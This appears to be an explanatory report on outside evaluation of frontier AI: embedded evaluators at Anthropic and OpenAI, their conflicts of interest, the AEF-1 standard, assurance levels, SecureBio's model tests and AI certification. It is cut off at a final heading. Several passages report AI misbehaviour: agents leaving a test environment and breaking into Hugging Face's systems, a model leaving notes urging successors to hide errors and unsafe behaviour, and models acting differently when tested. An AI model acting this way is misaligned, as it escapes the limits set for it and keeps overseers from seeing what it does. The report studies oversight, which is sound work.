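Anthropic promised Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 staff, access similar to the employee-level access it announced for METR about four weeks later. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whereas METR takes no fees from developers. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Anthropic's models, so a damaging report on those models could hurt its own sales.

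### Faculty's path from government work to Anthropic

Accenture gave the job to Faculty, an AI company it had bought six months earlier. Faculty started in London in 2014 and built much of its reputation on data and AI projects for the British government. Accenture cites an Early Warning System that Faculty developed for the National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic, and says Faculty has also worked in defence and infrastructure. Faculty also worked for the government's AI institute, which Accenture did not mention in its announcement.

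Like Scale AI, Faculty was always a commercial firm, so it never had to change from adviser to vendor. Government contracts gave it experience it could sell to others. By the time of the Anthropic agreement, it had tested models for several leading developers, though Accenture does not name them.

Accenture announced its purchase of Faculty in January 2026 and completed it on 16 March, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture already had a sales partnership with Anthropic, so the purchase gave Faculty a commercial tie to a company it would soon evaluate.

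### The agreement of 18 September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic chose Accenture as the first evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment.

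These "embedded evaluators" will have access "comparable to an employee's". They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also expects them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and says they can report incidents. Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. Evaluators can warn against a release, but Anthropic has not said they can stop one.

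Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, though this is not the price of a contract. Anthropic describes the money as building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include much other work. ABC Money points out that the sum is small for Accenture, whose revenue was $18.72 billion in a single quarter. Still, $200 million a year is a lot for AI evaluation, at 20 times the budget of the American government's testing centre. Accenture's announcement does not give its fee, team size or starting date.

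The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can do the same work for other developers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects frontier developers to use several evaluators at once.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that it was still working out many of the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Accenture would be free to publish a finding that Anthropic disliked. The October terms for METR's staff were clearer, allowing publication without prior approval.

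### What an evaluator can see from inside

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access comes too late or is too limited. A misaligned model could do damage inside the developer long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

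Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose well before there was a finished model, so Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it.

In another example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a developer trained away such a habit before release, a tester with access only to the finished model might never learn of it. An embedded evaluator could read the notes, ask who noticed them and when, and check whether the fix had removed the habit or only taught the model to conceal it.

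Tests of finished models still matter because customers use those models. But Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings of a test. Evidence from training and from everyday use within the company would help show whether they do.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Accenture has a promise of good access and plenty of money, but it is unknown how much its findings will affect Anthropic's decisions.

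Apollo Research proposed a design based on claims, adapted partly from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The developer states why it believes its models are safe, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each claim and reports publicly. A day later, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that Apollo thinks every frontier developer must be able to make about scheming. Those claims became the basis of its pilot at OpenAI.

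This approach could make audits easier to compare if every developer had to defend the same four claims with the same kinds of evidence. But an evaluator who checks only those claims may miss a danger that none of them covers, so evaluators also need time to search without a list. Apollo has a financial interest in the question, since it sells evaluations and signed a paid agreement with OpenAI less than seven weeks after it published the principles.

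### The risks of working inside

Suppose an inspector spends a year in the office of the company that makes the hospital's chatbot. The inspector needs the engineers' help to find the log files that matter among thousands, and eats lunch with them most days. The engineers could steer the inspector away from an embarrassing file without lying. After a few months, the inspector may also come to share the engineers' view of which problems are serious.

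Accenture describes its evaluators as working "alongside" Anthropic's internal teams. That could help Anthropic fix problems quickly, but it also makes it harder to distinguish assessing a company from supplying it with extra staff. If Faculty's people help design a safeguard and later test it, they will be judging their own work.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because developers fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and Accenture may end up working inside several developers. In a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, for example, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had to be escorted on site and could use only OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators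 could not separately disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Evaluators with deeper access can therefore learn more but publish less. Such access may also limit comparison between developers. A firm with staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to judge which was more careful, but the agreements protecting each company's secrets would probably prevent it from saying so.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

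Anthropic (2025) announced an expansion of its commercial partnership with Accenture on 9 December 2025. The two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also a large Anthropic customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no organisation had a larger deployment of Claude Code than Accenture.

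If Faculty found that a new Claude model occasionally sabotages the software it writes, a public report could delay the model's release and alarm clients whom Accenture had advised to adopt Claude. Those clients might also ask about software that Accenture's staff had written with Claude. This could easily cost Accenture more than it earns from evaluation.

Accenture would also suffer if it stayed silent and the fault later harmed a client. It therefore has a strong reason to tell Anthropic and make sure Anthropic fixes the problem, but much less reason to tell the public. The commercial tie threatens honest publication more than honest testing, so the undecided rules on reporting are especially important.

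Accenture's size gives it some protection against losing Anthropic. With about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of around $70 billion, it could survive that loss far more easily than Apollo could survive losing OpenAI. It also has OpenAI as an alternative partner. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before Anthropic's. But because Accenture works with both rivals, a reader could suspect it of going easy on either.

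Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the developer financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial criterion, but it is less certain that it meets the operational one, because so many of its staff work with Claude.

A strict separation between Faculty and the consultants who sell services based on Claude would help, but Accenture's announcement doesn't describe one. Separation is harder to achieve because Warner leads the evaluators and is also responsible for technology across the company. Investors evidently valued the connection with Anthropic. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement, according to ABC Money, though they had already climbed by about half since mid-June.

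### How the agreement compares with the evaluators' letter

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a member of METR's policy staff and the heads of several evaluation companies and non-profits.

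| Condition in the letter | The Accenture agreement, as announced |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: no frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, their pay does not depend on their findings, and they control what they write | Accenture is a separate listed company, but it has significant other business with Anthropic. Control over reports was unsettled |
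| Developers use several evaluators with different expertise and let them air disagreements | Anthropic promised to add others, and METR followed in October |
| Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, can speak directly to the board, and face only narrow, time-limited redactions | Anthropic said evaluators could report incidents and inform the public, but there were no rules on how |
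| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report | Anthropic pays directly, and Accenture has other income from Claude to lose |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Access is "comparable to an employee's", with no level of seniority given |

The agreement plainly fails the condition on other business. Tom's Guide also drew attention to this, citing the joint business group.

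It comes closest on access, but the difference in wording could matter. In a large company, most employees cannot open every training record or attend the meetings where the company decides whether to release a model. The letter therefore calls for the access that senior staff have when they do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant colleagues.

Funding is a less obvious weakness. The $1 billion investment is expected, not guaranteed. The agreement is also non-exclusive, which makes it easier for Anthropic to punish Accenture for a harsh report without dismissing it, by giving more work to an evaluator it prefers. A guaranteed multi-year fee, with strict limits on when Anthropic could end the contract, would come closer to the arrangement requested in the letter.

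A ban on other significant business with developers would exclude many large consultancies, leaving more work for specialist evaluators such as those several signatories run. This commercial interest doesn't make the condition wrong, since accountants have long accepted similar restrictions, and signatories such as Hinton and Russell have no evaluation firm to promote.

### Why Anthropic is paying directly

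Anthropic agrees with its critics that evaluators should eventually be funded differently. It wants pooled or government funding, which it had already proposed in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. No such system exists yet, and Anthropic says it is paying Accenture itself in the meantime because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

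Anthropic also planned to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that the company was in talks with METR and other organisations about pilots that those organisations would fund themselves. This is a sensible way to learn, especially if paid and unpaid evaluators examine the same question and both can publish their answers.

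Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator, but a weaker reason to choose one with a large business in Claude. Anthropic says it chose Accenture for its understanding of how companies and governments use AI in practice. Accenture can also hire far more people than specialist non-profits can. Even so, Anthropic could have given Accenture a supporting role and put an evaluator without other business ties in charge.

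Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. A few very large evaluators working inside every frontier developer could create that problem, even if each were honest.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September, after Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI chose four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

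In addition to Apollo's pilot, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will use its tools to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. This looked much like contract work to thezvi, and that is a fair description. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat its work as an independent audit.

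METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, which gives it more freedom than checking a fixed list of claims would. However, OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two had not yet agreed on the terms of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

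Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right dangers. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In early 2027 it hopes to spend about eight more weeks studying how test results influence the decision to release a model. The second project may be more valuable, since good tests are of little use if managers can ignore the results.

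OpenAI is paying Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will see full reports and can speak directly with the evaluators. This partly meets the letter's condition on access to boards and means that information redacted from public reports need not be withheld from directors.

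Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the internal messaging system. She argued that conversations with staff reveal an evaluator's blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which would probably discourage employees from reporting anything awkward.

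OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. All three had worked closely with outside evaluators, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with outsiders.

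OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that embedded evaluation has no established standards. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The projects are useful, but thezvi identified a large gap in them, since none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On paper, at least, Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to check this.

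### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Goodfire's selection raised an unusual conflict-of-interest question because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had invested in the company in April 2025. Goodfire's staff will now see confidential details of how OpenAI trains its models. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its shares, the evaluators' standard AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not automatically bar it from the work.

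Anthropic's investment was small. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts it at $1 million, citing *The Information*. Goodfire raised $50 million in that round. A stake of that size is unlikely to give Anthropic much influence or to make Goodfire hostile to OpenAI. The more realistic worry is that shareholders sometimes receive private information about a company's work. Goodfire could largely address this concern by publishing the size of Anthropic's current stake and what information Anthropic is entitled to receive.

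According to the same report, a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026 for more than $5 billion, over four times its $1.25 billion valuation that February. Goodfire's managers declined because they thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. The refusal kept OpenAI from owning its assessor, but Goodfire's business plan depends on being welcome at the companies whose models it examines.

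## AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in the autumn of 2026 that no established standards existed for evaluators working inside a developer. Evaluators had already written a standard for ordinary outside testing. That standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), dates from 4 December 2025. It covers the access, time and freedom an evaluator needs, and what the evaluator should disclose about its ties to the developer. It does not prescribe particular tests or define a safe score.

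### Why evaluators wrote their own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded that December, published the standard. Transluce, one of the eight, seems to have led the effort, since its *Governance* page describes it as the Forum's founder and chair. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and is the first-named author of AEF-1. The reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also names Charles Foster of METR as a co-author, along with Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks.

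Evaluators had a practical reason to agree on terms. They have little power over developers and, as NPR reported, no uniform set of rules. A developer can easily refuse a small non-profit that asks for two more weeks with a model. If most well-known evaluators ask for the same conditions, refusing is more awkward, and readers of the report can see which conditions were not met.

The Forum's members also benefit from a standard that calls for more access and time, which make their work easier and more impressive. But it places demands on them as well as on developers, requiring them to disclose awkward facts about their funding and staff.

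In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum pointed to three early users of AEF-1: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all founding members. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) records that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions, which is better evidence that people outside the group find the standard useful.

### What an evaluator must have and disclose

The technical conditions are fairly demanding. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, meaning it can put any question to the model instead of submitting a fixed list. Ideally, it can also examine the model's internal workings.

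The evaluator needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, because a first attempt often measures the test setup more than the model. If an AI agent fails a biology task because it cannot open a data file, the evaluator has to repair the tool and run the task again before concluding anything about the model's skill. The evaluator also needs enough time for a thorough assessment, and it needs what AEF-1 calls analytic autonomy, the freedom to decide what to examine, how to examine it and how to present the results.

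Under AEF-1, a developer may pay its evaluator but may not control it. Section 2.2 includes the condition that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", where the system provider is usually the developer. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and any staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies in each public report and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

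SecureBio's publication rules show how an evaluator can apply the standard without disclosing sensitive information. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but it cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm, and tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

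The evaluator then compares the finished assessment with a checklist at the end of the standard. Some entries are statements to confirm, such as the one about control, and others are questions, such as whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer. Readers can check some of the evaluator's answers about itself against public facts, such as an employee's published career history, but have to trust it about others, such as how freely it chose its methods.

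### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In late 2026 SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, and reviewed its own work against AEF-1. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on Monday 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

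SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and had the updated versions for only six of them. This was still an improvement on the spring, when it had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April.

SecureBio also disclosed which versions of the model it tested. OpenAI normally protects against biological misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges even if the model would have answered. SecureBio tested a version with the biological classifiers turned off, a "railfree" version with neither protection, and versions with all the safeguards customers would get.

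The first version, with classifiers off, scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline was 21.6%. The railfree version scored 69.8% on a test of whether an agent can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, slightly below the earlier GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. These scores measure what the model knows and can do, but not how much help an ordinary customer could get, because the versions on sale have safeguards.

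The most important finding was that, with classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so customers would probably have noticed no difference. But the model's own refusals are the remaining protection if someone tricks the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for trusted users.

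The dates show that SecureBio found the problem within the first week, which gave OpenAI time to respond before release. If SecureBio had received the model on 10 November, it might have found the same weakness but been unable to test the fix. The dates also show that the fixed version got less scrutiny than the original. The fixed version refused every request in the test that exposed the problem, which is encouraging, but OpenAI knew by then what SecureBio had found, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request while still answering related ones.

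Writing only "an outside evaluator found that the model refused 100% of requests" in a system card would have been accurate but much less informative.

### What the standard cannot compel

AEF-1 does not give SecureBio a right to access OpenAI's next model. OpenAI can offer five days instead of three weeks, or withhold the version without guardrails. SecureBio can then only accept and disclose the limits, or decline. A developer could also hire an assessor that has not adopted the standard.

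AEF-1 is used to judge an evaluation after it has taken place, so it presupposes an evaluator with access to a model. Adan and colleagues examine the earlier problem of who controls the computers, data, funding and model access that an evaluator needs. They studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and coded what every member institute did in three joint tests by the international network of government institutes.

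Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources achieved partial independence at most. In the government network, the institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no published record of it running a model. This suggests that an institute can be credited as an author of an evaluation that it might be unable to repeat, although the record may be incomplete and does not prove that Kenya lacked the ability.

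The same reasoning applies to better-funded evaluators. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor generally cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, METR controls its grants but only partly controls its free tokens.

### Joe Bak-Coleman's objections

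On 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman argued in a blog post that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between employers. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. In a second post on 3 December, Bak-Coleman argued that the standard was inadequate.

One complaint is that AEF-1 largely ignores existing work on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and Bak-Coleman counts around a third as citations of the authors' own work. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, though it also covers access, computing power and methods, while the medical journal editors' policy on conflicts takes about a page. Evaluators could have borrowed more from medicine, which has decades of experience with companies that fund studies of their own products.

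The objection about employment is the easiest to verify. The checklist question in section 2.4 covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover someone who resigned from the developer last month, finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job, so it missed the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. He then co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

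The standard is better than its checklist on this point because Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. METR did disclose the job talks. But a general duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, which people often do badly. A specific question about the past four years and any job discussions would take a few minutes to answer.

Competitors of the assessed developer can also hold stakes in the evaluator, which is a subtler problem. Section 2.2 bars the assessed developer from controlling the evaluator but has no equivalent rule for its competitors, so a stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire only has to be disclosed. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the American heart associations' rules for medical guidelines, which let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

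The omission is odd because the employment question mentions competitors. The Forum's September letter partly fills the gap for embedded evaluators, since its ownership condition covers every frontier developer. However, the letter is a public appeal and has no checklist.

For relatives, AEF-1 covers only direct shareholdings of a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation firm and then assesses that company. None of the standard's specific questions would reveal the gift, or the close friendships that METR has disclosed voluntarily. Friendship is hard to define on a form, but the Forum could easily add a question about large shareholdings held by siblings.

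The fear of losing future access is the most serious objection and the hardest to fix with a form. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. Adan and colleagues reach a similar view from research on academics who depend on technology companies. These academics may avoid findings that could jeopardize their access, even when nobody censors them. The Forum seems to agree that the problem is real, because its letter calls for protection from retaliation, which an evaluator cannot secure alone.

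Bak-Coleman's last objection is that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The control condition in section 2.2 concerns the system provider, so a foundation that owns Anthropic shares and funds an evaluator of Anthropic would not breach it. It is unclear whether the general duty to disclose conflicts covers a donor's investments. Unlike a developer with a contract, a donor with a large holding may never have discussed a particular evaluation.

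Most of these gaps are omissions from the list of questions, and the Forum could close several of them in a second version.

### Four levels of assurance

Even when evaluators have perfect working conditions, a reader still doesn't know how confident to be in their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Brundage heads AVERI, another founding member of the Forum, so the proposal comes from much the same circle as AEF-1.

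The scale depends on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all of its staff's use of its newest model.

At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited period. The auditor might read monitoring records the developer supplied and interview the engineers responsible. It would see some confidential evidence but would largely have to trust that the records were complete.

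At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. The auditor might draw its own sample from the computer logs, compare it with the monitoring records and ask whether managers acted on the alarms.

AAL-3 demands more than AAL-2, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception. Because an auditor at AAL-4 could not assume that the logs were genuine, it would need some way to detect altered records or a hidden computing cluster. It would also keep checking as the model and the company changed. Two rival governments might want this degree of certainty before relying on each other's promises about AI.

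According to RockCyber, a security firm that summarised the proposal for business customers, AAL-1 is feasible and a suitable baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 is partly feasible and a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

Brundage and colleagues made that assessment in January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators inside. Embedded evaluators should make AAL-2 easier to reach, because they can look for evidence instead of waiting to receive it. The top levels are still far off, because these arrangements rely on the developer to cooperate.

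SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why an evaluator's working conditions and the confidence its results support need separate measures. The test could meet every condition in AEF-1 and still support only a modest level of assurance, because SecureBio spent three weeks on one kind of danger in one model. A completed AEF-1 checklist would show that the test was fair, but not that it was comprehensive or that the model was safe.

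Most companies that buy AI products are not dealing with frontier developers, and RockCyber advises them to use the distinction behind the levels rather than copy the levels wholesale. For example, a hospital with two favourable reports on a chatbot should ask whether each assessor saw confidential evidence or only read the developer's website.

### How governments would standardise the tests

The government institutes have concentrated on evaluation methods. Their international network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, published its best-practice guidance in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The ten members describe outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI and want internationally recognised approaches to measurement.

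The network's guidance covers only automated evaluations, which are the easiest to standardise because a computer can give every model the same questions, tools and number of attempts. But much of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from people testing models themselves. SecureBio's virologists, for example, questioned GPT-6.2 Astra as well as running automated tests, and the guidance would not make their judgements comparable with another team's.

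Members of the network also published essays on evaluation. According to UK AISI, Canada's contribution argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, with exceptions for material such as biological datasets and tricks for defeating safeguards, which could help criminals or spoil the test if published. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their results will inform. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic chatbot would then favour testing whether it misses heart attacks over testing its general medical knowledge.

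The network has not settled how evaluators should report results. UK AISI reported that participants thought a template for outside evaluators' reports could be useful but were unsure how flexible it should be, given how widely evaluations vary. The more rigid the template, the easier reports would be to compare, but the greater the risk that it might leave no room for the most interesting finding.

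In the United States, NIST has been drafting a broader standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV was one of the first two topics in NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025. A finished draft would still be only a proposal, which the private standards bodies could change.

Developers want to influence standards too. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) called for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix. There is a good technical case for this, because a test plan for software that reads X-rays is poorly suited to a model that can write code, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack. The industry group also recommended that the guidance outline practices from its own recent reports, including one on third-party assessments. Developers would prefer a standard they already meet,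 just as evaluators would prefer one that gives them more time.

The most specific of these efforts is STREAM, a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. They want developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM and argues that fuller reporting would let many more experts suggest improvements, including experts no developer has invited to see confidential details.

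STREAM's authors include Nedungadi and Donoughe, who also worked on AEF-1, and METR's Chris Painter. The overlap helps keep the documents consistent. It also means a few organisations, mostly American or British, have written much of the guidance that readers will use to judge those organisations' work.

### What remains hard to compare

The five efforts cover different parts of an assessment, so an evaluator could follow several at once.

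| Document | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Working conditions and disclosure of conflicts | Which tests to run and what result is acceptable |
| Government network's guidance | Methods for automated tests | Expert red teaming and audits of whole companies |
| NIST's outline | A general approach to testing many kinds of AI | Whether frontier models will get separate guidance |
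| STREAM | How developers report chemical and biological tests | Other dangers, and the quality of outsiders' access |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence an audit can support | The tests behind the conclusion |

Small choices in scoring can still make two results look different when the models behaved identically. SecureBio's 61% in virology excludes questions the model refused to answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 49 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 61% if the evaluator excludes refusals and 49% if they count as wrong. The first figure better estimates what the model knows, and the second is closer to what a user would experience. An evaluator could use either method and still meet every condition in AEF-1. A good report would state the scoring method, but a reader who saw only the two percentages in a news story would probably conclude that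 one model was more dangerous.

Another difficulty is that evaluators cannot repeat the whole of an assessment that uses secret test questions, like those in Scale AI's DualChem. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself so that it can check whether models do noticeably worse on them than on tasks it has shared, which would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared ones. It also gives developers summary scores so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

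Evaluation results get harder to compare as the systems being tested become more complex. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation. Two evaluators who give a model the same questions might get similar scores, but if they gave two teams of agents the same month of office work, differences in the tools, instructions and software could easily outweigh differences between the models.

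For now, the most reliable comparisons come from one evaluator giving the same test to many models. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-6 Astra, and that ranking is fairly trustworthy. No similar comparison exists for how well each company supervises its models, which the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are supposed to find out.

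## Audit firms and AI certificates

A hospital that buys a chatbot is more likely to receive a certificate than a report like SecureBio's. Certification is the most established part of the assurance business. Many of its sellers are accountants and data security auditors who built their reputations in those fields and began assessing AI systems once there was a standard to check them against.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

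SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI standards, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in 2023. In July, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The companion adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

If the developer of the hospital's chatbot wants a certificate, it buys the standard, writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for its systems, assesses the risks and keeps records of what it does. It then chooses a certifier and pays the fee. The certifier's auditors read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of the records, and a colleague who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

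ISO and IEC sell the standards but do not certify anyone. A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier for a fee. According to ISO (2025), these bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. The hospital does not choose or pay the certifier, even though the certificate is partly for its benefit.

IEC (2025) classifies this work as third-party assessment. It would be second-party work under the definitions in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the assurance trade, because the certifier has a contract with the company it audits.

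Certification began before the rules for certifiers were finished. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, about ten months before the rules for certifiers came out as ISO/IEC 42006. Early certifiers had general rules that were not written with AI in mind. ISO/IEC 42006 has sections on conflicts of interest and on the technical knowledge auditors need. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

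The rules on audit time may matter just as much. Certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to cut their price is to spend fewer days on the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how long an audit should take. The final draft from ISO (2025) bases this time on the number of people involved in developing and running the company's AI, adjusted for other factors. The draft also has a section on departing from this baseline, so the annex doesn't fully prevent certifiers from shortening audits.

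### What the certificate shows about the chatbot

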